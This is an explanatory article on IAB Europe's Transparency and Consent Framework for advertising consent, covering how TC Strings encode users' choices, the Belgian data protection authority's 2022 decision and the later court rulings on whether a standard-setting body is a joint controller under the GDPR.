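# What the Failure of the Advertising Industry's Consent Framework Suggests for AI Safety Codes

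## What is the Transparency and Consent Framework, and why did advertisers build it?

The Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF) is a set of rules and technical specifications for asking users of websites and apps whether advertising companies may use their personal data, and for passing the answer on to those companies. IAB Europe, the Brussels-based trade association for digital advertising, launched it in April 2018, a month before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Most people who browse the web in Europe have seen it as a pop-up asking them to accept a long list of "partners", and *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* (Morel, Santos and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for consent banners in the EU. In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority, with the agreement of other European authorities, found the framework unlawful, and litigation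 over that finding continued into 2026. The case is a well-documented example of an industry writing its own rules for obeying a law, so it may hold lessons for AI safety codes, the written commitments companies adopt on managing the risks of advanced AI.

### What the law requires before a company may track someone

Two European laws matter here. The older one is the ePrivacy Directive. Its Article 5(3) requires a company to get a person's consent before storing information on their phone or computer, or reading information already there, unless an exemption applies. The rule covers cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise a returning browser, and the advertising identifier on every Android phone.

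The GDPR governs what a company does with the data afterwards. It covers any information about an identifiable person, which can include a random number in a cookie if it singles out one person's browser. Whoever decides why and how to use the data is a "controller" and is responsible for that use. Parties who decide this together are "joint controllers". A controller needs a legal basis for each purpose. The GDPR offers six, and the TCF uses two of them, consent and legitimate interest.

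*To Be or Not to Be (in the EU)* (Stenwreth, Täng and Morel, 2024) lists five conditions for consent: the person must give it by a clear affirmative act, freely, for a specific purpose, with adequate information and without ambiguity. It must also come before any data collection, and the person must be able to withdraw it later. A pre-ticked box fails the first condition. Consent is probably not freely given if the user loses something by refusing.

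Legitimate interest is the basis that needs no consent. A company may rely on it if it has a genuine reason to use the data, such as preventing fraud, and the person's interests and rights do not outweigh that reason. The company makes this judgment itself. It must inform the person and respect an objection, but as Stenwreth and colleagues note, it does not need the person to take any affirmative action. An advertiser relying on legitimate interest may therefore use the data of someone who ignores a banner, because that person has not objected.

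### Why the industry wanted a single standard

Most of the data use at issue serves real-time bidding, an automated auction in which advertisers bid to show an advertisement to a particular user while a page loads. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Decision on the merits 21/2022 of 2 February 2022* (2022) describes it in detail. A publisher, which is a website or app with advertising space to sell, offers the space through a sell-side platform. An ad exchange then invites offers from demand-side platforms, which bid on behalf of advertisers. Data management platforms supply profiles of the people advertisers want to reach, built from browsing histories, social media, data brokers and offline records. Thousands of companies take part, auctioning billions of advertisements a day.

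The invitation to bid is called a bid request. It can include the address of the page, the make of the device, the user's location down to latitude and longitude, their year of birth, gender and interests, and several identification numbers that different companies use to recognise them. One exchange may send it to hundreds of companies. The two dominant protocols are Google's and OpenRTB, which comes from IAB Tech Lab, a New York standards body separate from IAB Europe.

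Under the GDPR, every company that receives a bid request and uses the data in it needs a legal basis for doing so, but almost none of them deals with the user. AdExchanger's *IAB Europe And IAB Tech Lab Go Live With GDPR Consent Framework* said at the launch that advertising technology companies have "no consumer touchpoints" and must rely on the publisher's connection to the user. So the publisher had to ask for consent on behalf of companies the user had never heard of, and send the answer to all of them before the auction ended.

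Doing that without a common format would have been very hard. According to *Global Vendor List* (Rijo, 2026), 953 advertising technology companies were registered with the framework in October 2026. If a thousand publishers had to agree separately with each of those companies on how to record a yes or a no, and on what "personalised advertising" covers, they would need some 950,000 arrangements. With a shared format, each party only has to learn that format. Users also benefit, because they see the same descriptions of purposes from one site to the next, and a refusal can at least be passed on to the companies it concerns.

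IAB Europe was open about its commercial motive. Its *Transparency & Consent Framework V2.0* (2019) gives the aim as standardising notices and signals so that "the digital advertising supply chain can continue to function" in line with the GDPR. That aim is not improper, and any serious attempt to apply the GDPR to these auctions would probably have needed some signal of this kind. But the argument only supports having a common signal. It leaves open which uses of data the signal should cover, on which legal basis, and whether personal data should go out to hundreds of bidders at all. The framework settled the first two questions, which are legal ones, in the same set of documents as the file format.

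### One page visit, step by step

In the framework, the publisher runs the site or app and chooses which companies may collect data there. A vendor is any advertising technology company registered with the TCF that receives the user's recorded choices and uses personal data. Vendors include exchanges, bidding platforms and data management platforms. A consent management platform supplies the software that shows the consent banner and records the user's answer in a coded line of characters called the TC String.

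1. The reader opens the page. The publisher's site loads the consent management platform's software, which checks whether the reader's device already holds an up-to-date TC String.
2. If there is none, the software shows the banner. It takes the purposes and their wording from the framework's documents, and the vendors from the Global Vendor List, a public register that IAB Europe maintains. The publisher decides how many of those vendors to include.
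3. The reader accepts, refuses, or opens a second screen to choose purpose by purpose and vendor by vendor.
4. The consent management platform turns these choices into a TC String and stores it, usually in a cookie named euconsent-v2. In an app it goes into the phone's local storage.
5. The page has an advertising space to fill. The publisher's ad server picks a sell-side platform, which picks an ad exchange, and the exchange sends out bid requests with the TC String attached.
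6. Each vendor that receives the request decodes the string, looks up its own number and checks what it may do.
7. The bidders reply, the exchange picks the winner, and the winning advertisement loads on the page.

On paper, the rules for these steps follow the law closely. Under IAB Europe's *Transparency & Consent Framework Policies* (2025), a consent management platform may record consent only after a clear affirmative action, and the detailed choices on the second screen must default to "no consent" or "off". A vendor that cannot read the string must assume it has no permission. The policies also warn publishers that naming an "unjustifiably large number of Vendors" may harm users' ability to make an informed choice, but they set no maximum.

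The design depends most on trust at step 6. Vendors may not pass personal data to another vendor unless the string shows that the recipient has a legal basis, and a vendor that receives data without one must quickly stop using it. The string travels with the data, but nothing in its format prevents a company from ignoring the string and keeping the data. Researchers have found many sites and apps that did not honour the string.

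### How to read a TC String

The string stores each choice as a single binary digit in a fixed position, so hundreds of companies can read the same record the same way. *The TC String Explained* (Salehin, 2026) decodes a 44-character example from March 2023 that begins "CPokAs". It contains the date, the consent management platform's number (68), the banner's language (English), the vendor list's version (187) and a yes to ten purposes.

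A simplified version of the framework, with three of its eleven purposes, shows how it works. Purpose 1 is storing or reading information on the user's device, which requires consent. Purpose 2 is choosing an advertisement from limited data, such as the page being read and the user's rough location, and a vendor may claim either consent or legitimate interest as its legal basis. Purpose 4 is choosing an advertisement from a profile of the user, which now requires consent.

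Suppose that three imaginary vendors want to use a reader's data. A and B ask for consent to every purpose. C asks for consent to Purposes 1 and 4 but claims a legitimate interest for Purpose 2. The reader agrees to Purposes 1 and 2 and refuses Purpose 4, then agrees to Vendor A and refuses B and C. The reader does not use the separate control for objecting to legitimate interests. The simplified string is 110 100 010 001.

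The first three digits, 110, record consent to the purposes, in order, and the next three, 100, record consent to the vendors. The 010 marks Purpose 2 as one for which the banner disclosed a legitimate interest and the reader did not object, and the final 001 marks Vendor C in the same way. To act on consent, a vendor needs a 1 both for the purpose and for itself, and the same rule applies to legitimate interest.

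| | Purpose 1: store or read information on the device | Purpose 2: choose an ad from limited data | Purpose 4: choose an ad from a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | Yes, by consent | Yes, by consent | No |
| Vendor B | No | No | No |
| Vendor C | No | Yes, by legitimate interest | No |

Although the reader refused Vendor C, C may still use some of their data. To prevent that, the reader would have had to find the objection control, which the policies allow a publisher to put on a second screen behind a link. Before 2023, C could even have used a profile to pick the advertisement, because the framework also let vendors claim a legitimate interest for Purpose 4 and the other personalisation purposes.

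A smaller flaw in the format was that a 0 for a vendor's legitimate interest could mean either that the user had objected or that the banner had never shown the user that vendor. The difference mattered for the framework's "special purposes", such as security and fraud prevention. Users cannot object to these, but a vendor may pursue them only if the banner has shown that vendor. According to IAB Europe's *All You Need to Know About the Transition to TCF v2.3* (2025), the latest full version removes the ambiguity by requiring an extra part of the string that records whether the banner showed each vendor.

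### Who runs the framework, and on what terms

Drafting began in February 2017. IAB Europe's own account, *Transparency & Consent Framework*, describes working groups of more than 70 member companies and trade associations. IAB Europe manages the framework and writes its policies, which it may change as it "reasonably determines is necessary". IAB Tech Lab writes the matching technical specifications. IAB Europe's members are companies and national advertising associations, and its chief executive told the Belgian authority at a hearing in June 2021 that it indirectly represents about 5,000 companies. Participation in the framework is voluntary, and companies can take part without being ordinary members of IAB Europe.

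Taking part in the framework is cheap. Vendors paid €1,200 a year in its early days. IAB Europe's *TCF Vendor and CMP annual fee* (2023) announced a rise from €1,500 to €1,575 for vendors and consent management platforms. The association says it runs the framework at cost. If all 953 vendors pay the full fee, they contribute about €1.5 million a year. Publishers pay nothing and do not have to register unless they build their own consent management platform, as IAB Europe's *TCF for Publishers* explains.

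Vendors and consent management platforms accept terms and conditions as well as the policies. A vendor fills in a compliance questionnaire and declares its purposes for using data, the legal basis for each purpose, the kinds of data it uses and how long it keeps them. A consent management platform must pass a validation test. All participants, including publishers, must state publicly that they comply. IAB Europe may suspend participants that break the rules, expel them for wilful or severe violations, and report them to data protection authorities.

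Participants remain legally responsible, however. The Belgian authority's inspectors pointed to clauses in the terms under which IAB Europe does not guarantee that anyone has collected consent lawfully, or that data processing connected with the framework complies with the GDPR. The policies describe participation as a "useful, indeed essential building block" for legal compliance, but in the same sentence as no substitute for each company's own responsibility. This is careful legal drafting, but a small publisher that installs a registered banner may still think it has met its legal obligations.

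### Versions

IAB Europe has revised the framework repeatedly, sometimes in response to courts and regulators.

- Version 1.1, 25 April 2018: the first release.
- Version 2.0, 21 August 2019: more finely divided purposes, and a new signal for users who object to a legitimate interest.
- Version 2.1, 19 August 2020: standard information on how long cookies last, following the EU Court of Justice's Planet49 ruling on cookie consent.
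- Version 2.2, 16 May 2023: an end to legitimate interest as a basis for personalised advertising and content, among changes that IAB Europe (2023) linked in part to its correction plan for the Belgian authority.
- Version 2.3, 19 June 2025: the compulsory record of which vendors the banner showed, with a transition period until 28 February 2026.
- Specifications 2.4, due on 23 July 2026 under IAB Europe's *TCF Policies v5.0.b and Specifications v2.4* (2026): new standard explanations in the banner, with deadlines of 23 October 2026 for websites and 23 February 2027 for apps and connected televisions.

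## What did the data protection authorities find unlawful?

In 2019 privacy campaigners, researchers and rights groups in several countries filed nine identical or very similar complaints against IAB Europe. The complainants included Johnny Ryan in Ireland, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom, and Katarzyna Szymielewicz in Poland, who acted through the Panoptykon Foundation. Four complaints went directly to the Belgian Data Protection Authority, and authorities in other countries forwarded the other five.

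A Belgian authority could decide for Europe because of the GDPR's "one-stop shop". When an organisation's use of data affects people in several countries, the authority in the country of its main office leads the case, and the other authorities concerned may object to its draft decision. IAB Europe's only registered office is in Brussels, so the Belgian authority led the case, and authorities from 21 other countries joined as concerned authorities.

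The Belgian authority's Inspection Service finished its investigation report in July 2020. The authority's Litigation Chamber, a panel of three, held a hearing on 11 June 2021 and sent a draft decision to the other authorities that November. Two of them objected. The Dutch authority wanted an answer to the claim that the framework made it impossible for people to exercise their data rights, and the Portuguese authority wanted IAB Europe to erase all unlawfully collected data at once. The Chamber revised its draft, and all the authorities concerned approved the new version, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The BE DPA to restore order to the online advertising industry* (2022). The Chamber issued decision 21/2022 on 2 February 2022.

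The complainants had limited their case to the TCF, so the Chamber did not rule on real-time bidding as a whole. It did examine whether the permissions recorded in a TC String could justify what vendors do with data in the auctions, since the framework is meant to provide that justification. IAB Europe's main defence was that TC Strings do not count as personal data. Even if they did, the association argued, it was not a controller, so the duties at issue fell on other companies. The Chamber rejected both arguments, and all its findings against IAB Europe depend on that rejection. These two questions became the main dispute on appeal.

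### No legal basis for the TC String

The Chamber reasoned that recording someone's answer to a consent banner uses personal data and so needs its own legal basis, which nobody had provided. Banners did not ask users for permission to store their preferences in a TC String, and users had no contract with IAB Europe or the consent management platform that could justify it. That left legitimate interest, which has three tests: a legitimate aim, necessity and the balance with the person's rights.

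The TC String passed two of these tests. The Belgian authority accepted that keeping proof of a user's choice is a legitimate aim, and that the string holds no more data than the aim requires. But the string failed the test that weighs this aim against users' rights. Nobody told users about the string, the cookie that holds it or their right to object. Users got a string even if they refused everything, and a large number of companies could read it.

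IAB Europe answered that no legal basis was necessary because the string was not personal data. The lack of a legal basis was probably the easiest infringement to fix. In a Q&A published a month after the decision, IAB Europe (2022) inferred that legitimate interest would be enough if banners told users about the string and let them object to it. The right to object is awkward to apply, though, because a website that keeps no record of a refusal has to ask again at the next visit.

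### Consent too vague to be valid

More seriously, the Chamber held that neither of the framework's two legal bases, consent and legitimate interest, was valid for what vendors do with personal data in the auctions.

Consent collected through the framework was not sufficiently free, specific, informed or unambiguous. Some descriptions of purposes were unclear or misleading. "Measure content performance", for example, gave users little idea what data the vendors would use or how long they would keep it. Banners did not list the categories of data. Vendors could also combine a bid request with data they already held about the user, but the framework gave them no way to disclose that data. There were also too many vendors for anyone to read about. The register listed 744 in June 2021, and spending one minute on each would have taken more than twelve hours.

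The GDPR also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. A user who withdrew consent got a new TC String, but the framework did not send it to the vendors that had acted on the old one. A vendor found out only when it next read the string. The Belgian authority added that a vendor that loses access to a user's data after a withdrawal may be unable to tell which user withdrew consent, and so may keep using the data it already has.

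IAB Europe replied that the framework named the companies, stated their purposes and offered a choice before any data moved, as several regulators had called for. It described this as an appropriate substitute for asking about each company's use of data as it happens. On appeal, IAB Europe also objected that the authority had assessed the legal bases without looking at any particular use of data. This objection has some merit, because no vendor or consent management platform took part in the proceedings. But the framework fixed the wording of the purposes, so a defect in that wording affected every banner that used it.

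Better wording can fix some of these defects. *TCF 2.2 has arrived*, by the law firm Reed Smith, explains that under version 2.2 of the framework users learn how many vendors are asking to use their data and how long vendors keep it for each purpose. But wording cannot reduce the number of recipients, and the Chamber said it was uncertain whether the framework, with its existing architecture and support for OpenRTB, could be reconciled with the GDPR at all.

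### Legitimate interest outweighed by users' interests

The Chamber then applied the three tests for legitimate interest to targeted advertising and profiling, and found that the vendors failed all of them. Their interests were stated too vaguely, because the framework prescribed general descriptions and, as the Chamber read its rules, forbade publishers and consent management platforms to add a fuller explanation. The use of data was not shown to be necessary, since nothing limited a bid request to the data an advertisement needed. Users' rights also outweighed the vendors' interests, because people could not reasonably expect so many companies to receive so much data about them.

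IAB Europe argued that each vendor must weigh its own interests against users' rights case by case, so an authority cannot rule out legitimate interest for all vendors in advance. Legitimate interest does normally work that way, but the argument is weaker for the TCF, where vendors shared the same purpose descriptions and the same method of distributing data. IAB Europe also cited a remark by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office that the industry was reforming real-time bidding, while the Belgian authority cited the same office's conclusion that legitimate interest is not a valid basis for real-time bidding.

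The Chamber's order was broader than its reasoning. The Chamber had examined only targeted advertising and profiling, and had expressly set aside purposes such as measuring audiences. Yet it ordered IAB Europe to prohibit participants from relying on legitimate interest, with no exception. IAB Europe called the scope of the order unclear and raised the point on appeal. The text of the decision supports that complaint. IAB Europe's 2023 revision followed the narrower reading, under which the prohibition covers only targeted advertising and profiling, so Vendor C in the earlier example can still claim a legitimate interest for Purpose 2.

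### Poor information

The Chamber found a separate breach of the duty to inform users, largely for the reasons that made consent invalid. It added that users could not easily find out which vendors would use their data for which purpose, and that no one told them IAB Europe could demand the consent records that platforms and vendors keep. IAB Europe again argued that only a controller owes users this information.

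The inspectors had also criticised IAB Europe's own privacy policy, which was available only in English. The association said the policy covered its websites and its contacts at participating companies, and its readers were mainly professionals. The Chamber did not rely on this criticism in its finding.

### No safeguard against forged consent

A TC String is easy to alter. If someone changes the first six digits of the earlier example from 110 100 to 111 111, the string records consent to all three purposes and all three vendors, including those the reader refused. The Belgian Data Protection Authority found no technical or organisational measure to ensure that a string was valid, or that a vendor had received it rather than made it up. A consent management platform could therefore produce a "false consent" for every purpose and every vendor.

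The Chamber called this "theoretically possible" and did not find that anyone had done it. It still treated the lack of safeguards as a serious offence and a fundamental point of its decision, because the GDPR requires a controller to secure personal data in advance. If the string is wrong, companies the user rejected may receive the user's data, or vendors may use it for purposes the user refused.

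IAB Europe defended itself by pointing to its policies, which forbade vendors to create or alter strings, required participants to report breaches and allowed IAB Europe to suspend offenders. The Chamber took the rule against forgery as a sign that IAB Europe knew of the risk, and this contributed to its finding of negligence. The complainants cited a letter from February 2020 in which IAB Europe had told the inspectors that the duty to report breaches "is not currently monitored" and would be difficult to monitor.

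A digital signature on each consent string would let a vendor detect any later change. But it would not help if the consent management platform itself recorded consent the user never gave, because the platform would sign that string too. To detect this, someone has to compare what users did on a website with what the string records.

### The TCF Vendor Compliance Programme

IAB Europe did check some participants. It had monitored consent management platforms since 2019. In February 2021, its *Request for Proposal* (2021) invited contractors to bid to audit vendors on live websites. The resulting TCF Vendor Compliance Programme began on 1 September 2021, less than three months after the hearing. IAB Europe (2021) said it would regularly monitor top websites in key markets and could also act on reports from participants. It would look for vendors that stored information on a device without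 consent, created their own TC Strings or passed data to companies that had no legal basis for using it.

A vendor found in breach for the first, second or third time faced no sanction if it fixed the problem within 28 days. Otherwise, IAB Europe would remove it from the vendor list until it did. For a fourth breach within twelve months, IAB Europe would suspend the vendor immediately, for at least 14 days and until the vendor had fixed every fault. IAB Europe's rules for consent management platforms were similar, but gave them ten business days to fix a breach.

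The Belgian Data Protection Authority called the vendor sanctions "permissive and not dissuasive", but it slightly misstated the rules. It wrote that a vendor could admit to three breaches without any sanction before the 28 days began. In IAB Europe's text, the 28 days apply to each of those breaches, and IAB Europe, not the vendor, identifies them.

The correction makes little difference to the criticism. Suppose IAB Europe catches a vendor in September, December and March, and the vendor fixes the fault on the last permitted day each time. The vendor has had 84 days of grace without losing a day's business. If IAB Europe catches it again in June, it loses two weeks' business. A vendor caught only once every five months never reaches four breaches in twelve months, so it can continue indefinitely.

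Giving a company 28 days to repair software it has misconfigured seems reasonable, but deliberate offenders can plan around the limits. The threat of suspension was real, at least for consent management platforms. IAPP's *IAB Europe enforcing consent collection framework* (September 2021), citing the trade publication Digiday, reported that IAB Europe had warned several of them and suspended "one or two".

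The programme also came too late to help IAB Europe's case, because the Chamber judged the framework as it stood in June 2021. The Chamber even treated the programme's announcement as proof that the framework had not previously met its security obligations. That seems harsh, because it gives an organisation under investigation a reason to delay improvements.

### Missing paperwork, and allegations that failed

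Three further breaches followed from treating IAB Europe as a controller.

- **Records.** IAB Europe's records of how it used personal data left out the TCF, apart from the administration of its membership. It relied on an exemption for organisations with fewer than 250 employees. The Chamber held that the exemption did not apply, because IAB Europe's access to consent records was more than occasional.
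- **Impact assessment.** IAB Europe had not assessed the framework's risks to people's rights. It argued that the TCF also had uses outside advertising and that OpenRTB could run without it. The Chamber considered this irrelevant, since the choices recorded in the framework affected how vendors used data in the auctions.
- **Data protection officer.** IAB Europe had not appointed an officer to oversee its compliance. It described itself as a trade association whose main business was providing information and tools. The Chamber replied that the TCF was one of its core activities and involved regular, systematic monitoring of people on a large scale.

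The Belgian authority did not uphold every allegation. It found no breach of the rules on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, because the TC String contains none. It also lacked evidence that anyone kept strings for too long or that people had been unable to exercise their data rights. It found an infringement of the rules on transferring data outside Europe but imposed no sanction, because it lacked evidence about actual transfers. These findings cover only the small amount of data in the TC String, not the much larger amount in a bid request.

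### What IAB Europe had to do

The Chamber ordered IAB Europe to:

1. provide a valid legal basis for recording and sharing users' preferences, and prohibit participants from relying on legitimate interest;
2. monitor the framework effectively, so that TC Strings remain accurate and confidential;
3. audit strictly the organisations that join;
4. prevent banners from ticking consent by default or automatically authorising vendors that rely on legitimate interest;
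5. make consent management platforms inform users in a uniform way that complies with the GDPR;
6. add the TCF to its records of data use;
7. carry out an impact assessment that also covers the effects on OpenRTB auctions;
8. appoint a data protection officer.

It had two months to submit an action plan and, once the authority approved the plan, six months to carry it out. The penalty for missing either deadline was €5,000 a day.

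In *Impossible Asks*, a scholarly analysis of the decision, Veale, Nouwens and Santos call these orders "simple-looking". The last three are mostly administrative, but the fifth is harder than it sounds. The Chamber wanted the information to be precise, concise and understandable, and a precise account of what hundreds of vendors do with personal data will be long.

The Chamber concluded that using personal data in OpenRTB auctions, on the basis of choices recorded under the framework's then-current version, was incompatible with the GDPR. That is hard to reconcile with IAB Europe's position that the authority had not found the use of the framework illegal. IAB Europe also concluded that the authority wanted "more TCF, not less". The orders partly support this, since they require repairs and do not ban the framework. The complainants had asked for much more, including a ban on using the TC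 String and a penalty of €25,000 a day.

### Did all the data have to be deleted?

The Chamber did not order IAB Europe to delete everything collected through the framework, although both the complainants and the Portuguese authority had asked for something like this. Accounts of the decision often say that it did. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report, for example, listed "the permanent deletion of personal data already being processed under the TCF system" among the orders.

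In paragraph 535 of its decision, the Belgian Data Protection Authority explained that it could not require IAB Europe to remove all existing TC Strings, because they are on users' devices, where IAB Europe has no control over them. IAB Europe had to delete only the strings it still held from "global scope", a discontinued feature that applied one choice across many websites. IAB Europe estimated that global scope accounted for at most 0.5% of the choices collected.

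This did not make the remaining data lawful to keep. In the same paragraph, the Chamber wrote that publishers and consent management platforms were responsible for ensuring that nobody kept using unlawfully collected data, and for having it removed. But none of them was a defendant, so the decision did not order them to do this. An authority would have had to bring further cases to enforce that duty.

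### The fine

The Chamber fined IAB Europe €250,000. For the most serious breaches, the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or, for a business, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The Belgian authority put IAB Europe's 2020 revenue at €2,471,467. Four per cent of that is just under €99,000, so the maximum was €20 million. The fine was 1.25% of the maximum but about 10% of the association's revenue.

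The Chamber held it against IAB Europe that the breaches had lasted since May 2018, or since August 2019 for legitimate interest, and that the association had done nothing concrete to reduce the harm to users. It also noted that IAB Europe had not followed up its discussions about an officially approved code of conduct since June 2020. However, the Chamber accepted IAB Europe's objection to any calculation based on the turnover of IAB Inc., the American organisation that licenses the IAB name, because it agreed that the two were independent.

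This fine was substantial for a small association but tiny for the industry behind it. In June 2021 the framework had 818 paying participants, made up of 744 vendors and 74 consent management platforms. Each paid €1,200 a year, for a total of €981,600. Split equally, the fine would have cost each participant about €306, or roughly three months' fees. The Chamber fined only IAB Europe, however, and did not require the participants to pay anything.

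The daily penalty of €5,000 could have cost IAB Europe more than the fine. It would have matched the fine after 50 days and reached €1,825,000 after a year, about three quarters of the association's 2020 revenue. However, the penalty for failing to make the corrections could start only six months after the authority had approved the action plan.

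## Can the body that writes a standard be held responsible for it?

IAB Europe appealed on 4 March 2022, still denying that it was a controller. In the appeal, it described itself as a small trade association that offered companies a standard and had no access to their users' data. Early in the case, it had compared the complaints from the browser company Brave and others to holding road builders accountable for drivers who speed or park illegally.

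The appeal went to the Market Court, the section of the Brussels Court of Appeal that reviews the Belgian authority's decisions. The Market Court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR, received an answer on 7 March 2024 and gave its final judgment on 14 May 2025 (Brussels Court of Appeal, 2025). It annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds, but then decided the substance itself and ruled against IAB Europe on nearly every point.

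### The test for a joint controller

Under the GDPR, a controller determines the purposes and means of using personal data. The means include whose data and which data a company uses, who receives the data and how long anyone keeps it.

Companies can become joint controllers without agreeing to. Orrick's *CJEU Issues Landmark Adtech Decision on Personal Data and Joint Control* (2024) explains that their separate decisions need only converge and complement each other, and that they may be involved at different stages and to different degrees. The Court of Justice reads the definition broadly because the GDPR aims at "a high level of protection" of people's rights (judgment quoted in *CJEU Case C-604/22 / Judgment*, a 2024 summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA).

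There was a precedent for holding a party responsible for personal data it could not access. According to *Belgian GBA imposes fine on IAB Europe*, a note by the law firm VBB, the Belgian authority relied in 2022 on the *Wirtschaftsakademie* judgment. In that case, the Court of Justice held that the operator of a Facebook fan page shared responsibility for its visitors' data, although Facebook gave the operator only anonymous statistics.

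A consent management platform that joins the TCF must follow every policy that applies to it, including IAB Europe's enforcement decisions, and must implement the whole specification except features marked as optional. The policies and specification govern the means of processing, including how the platform records a reader's answer, what goes into the TC String, how the platform stores the string and how vendors read it.

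IAB Europe also fixes the purposes that a banner can ask about, so a TC String can only record answers to questions IAB Europe has written. The Court of Justice identified the purpose of the string itself with the framework's aim of letting companies buy and sell advertising space in line with the GDPR. IAB Europe shares that aim as the companies' trade association. Kristof Van Quathem, one of IAB Europe's lawyers in the case, objected on the legal blog Inside Privacy that on this reading a purpose can be "very abstract". His criticism is fair, because nearly every trade body wants its members' business to continue, so this half of the test will exclude few trade bodies.

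The law firm Freshfields notes that IAB Europe maintains the Global Vendor List, which determines who may take part in the framework. A company not on the list has no position in the TC String, so the string cannot record consent for it.

The Court of Justice gave weight to IAB Europe's power to suspend participants, because a suspended company can no longer rely on the assurance of GDPR compliance that the framework is supposed to provide. The comparison with road builders suits a body that only publishes a specification, but IAB Europe also decided who could use its framework and on what conditions.

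### The Court of Justice's judgment

A TC String does not name anyone, and the simplified string in the earlier example, 110 100 010 001, could belong to thousands of readers. But when the consent management platform's software loads the banner, it also receives the reader's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024) that the string is personal data if someone can link it, by reasonable means, to an identifier such as an IP address and so identify the user. This is true even if IAB Europe cannot make that link without outside help.

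The court held that a trade body is a joint controller if, on the facts of the case, it influences the use of personal data for its own purposes and so determines the purposes and means of that use jointly with its members. The ruling concerned a body whose framework contains binding technical rules and detailed rules on storing and passing on the data. Such a body can be a joint controller even if it has no direct access to the data.

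The court then limited that responsibility. Joint control over recording a user's preferences in a TC String "does not extend automatically" to what companies later do based on those preferences, such as passing them to third parties or showing a personalised advertisement. This follows the court's 2019 judgment in Fashion ID. IAB Europe's *CJEU Judgement of 7 March 2024 in TCF Case* (2024) summarises that judgment as finding that a website operator and a social media company were joint controllers for only part of a longer chain of data use.

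IAB Europe is not automatically a controller for a later use. As SCL's *Belgian Market Court confirms limited role of IAB Europe in the TCF* explains, it would be one if someone established that it had influenced the purposes and means of that use.

### How the Market Court applied it

The Court of Justice had left the facts for the Belgian Market Court to check, and IAB Europe denied having any right to data that would identify a user. The Market Court pointed to clauses in the framework's policies that require consent management platforms to give IAB Europe access to their consent records on request, and vendors to supply any information it reasonably requests to check compliance. The judges thought it indisputable that IAB Europe or the participants could identify people with this information. That seems too confident about IAB Europe itself, since the clauses quoted in the judgment do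 not mention IP addresses. But the outcome did not depend on it, because the judges also held, following the Court of Justice, that it did not matter whether IAB Europe itself could identify anyone.

In its 2024 analysis, IAB Europe also correctly pointed out that the Court of Justice had assumed companies must accept the TCF to join the association, when several members do not use it. The error made little difference. The Market Court accepted that companies choose whether to take part in the framework, but held that those that do must handle users' preferences as its rules require.

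For that reason the court refused to treat the TCF as merely a standard. It wrote that the framework "makes certain processing happen in a certain way", and would not work otherwise. The court also had evidence of actual data use, which bailiffs and a notary had formally recorded for the complainants in February 2021. IAB Europe had once played a more direct part, when the discontinued "global scope" feature let consent management platforms store TC Strings in a shared cookie on consensu.org, a domain that IAB Europe had registered and managed. As for IAB Europe being a small association, the judges noted that its board included Microsoft and Google.

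A controller must be able to prove that it complies with the GDPR, and much of IAB Europe's appeal failed for lack of proof. IAB Europe produced no document showing that it had taken users' reasonable expectations into account. It had not told users that it was a controller, who received their TC Strings or how long anyone would keep them. It cited its validation of consent management platforms, but the judges described this as a one-time check of the software, which could not show that any individual string was genuine. The framework's status as a contract did not release IAB Europe from its duties either. The judges reasoned that the duty to take protective measures would have no effect if joint controllers could escape it by agreement.

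IAB Europe had also asked for a lower fine, arguing that five of the six infringements rested on its supposed responsibility for later uses. The Market Court confirmed the full €250,000 fine and infringements of twelve GDPR provisions. In its statement that day, IAB Europe (2025) said the court had "upheld only part" of the decision, and did not mention the fine.

The Market Court also took the strict view that IAB Europe and the participants were equally responsible for the TC String, though joint control does not have to mean equal responsibility. It gave two reasons. Joint controllers must agree on who does what and make the main points of that agreement available to users, but IAB Europe and the participants showed the court no such agreement. The court also regarded them all as large or significant users of personal data, a description that fits Google better than some of the several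 hundred vendors.

### Why responsibility stopped at the auctions

The Belgian authority had gone further and treated IAB Europe as jointly responsible for data use in the OpenRTB auctions. It reasoned that the TCF exists to serve those auctions, because IAB Europe collects users' preferences and passes them on so that publishers and vendors can use those users' data. IAB Europe replied that the two systems are independent, since vendors can bid through OpenRTB without joining the TCF.

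The Market Court rejected the authority's finding, mainly because the decision contradicted itself. The authority called IAB Europe a joint controller for the data use that followed from users' preferences, but wrote in another paragraph that it played a central role in OpenRTB without being a controller there. The court added that the complaints covered only the TCF and that the authority's own inspectors had written that IAB Europe was not a controller for operations carried out entirely under the OpenRTB protocol, and no document before the court showed otherwise.

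The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) acknowledges this defeat alongside the points the authority won. The court expressly declined to endorse the finding that IAB Europe is a controller for OpenRTB and said the evidence did not support it. The complainants' lawyers, Debusseré and Roex, therefore go too far when they argue that the court did not decide the question. They are right, however, that their clients had never argued the point, so the court rejected it on a thin record.

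A better-prepared case might have started from IAB Europe's list of purposes, which defines the uses of data that vendors may declare, including choosing an advertisement from a profile. Most of those uses take place after the platform has created the TC String, so IAB Europe seems to have some influence over the purposes of later data use. But each vendor decides which purposes to declare and whether to pursue them, and IAB Europe does not oblige anyone to build a profile. The Market Court did not discuss this argument when it dealt with the auctions.

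### Does liability deter bodies from writing standards?

IAB Europe's chief executive, Townsend Feehan, said in IAB UK's *IAB Europe to appeal APD's ruling* that legislators could not have meant such a body to answer for the data use of an entire industry. The association warned from the outset of a "perverse effect" beyond advertising, in which other organisations would stop investing in standards that protect users.

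The financial worry is justified. AdExchanger's *IAB Europe wins Belgian DPA approval*, written before the Court of Justice ruled, reported that IAB Europe, as a joint controller, could have to pay a full GDPR penalty and then recover the other companies' shares from them. Feehan called that "financially unsustainable". The maximum fine was about eight times IAB Europe's 2020 revenue, so the association could not have survived a penalty near the top of the range.

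There is also a legal difficulty, which a lawyer named Fava raised in Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service. The GDPR provides for officially approved codes of conduct, in which industry bodies are meant to specify how companies should comply. But a body that does so influences how companies use personal data, which is part of the test for a joint controller. The law might therefore deter industry bodies from writing the codes it was meant to encourage. Neither court answered this directly.

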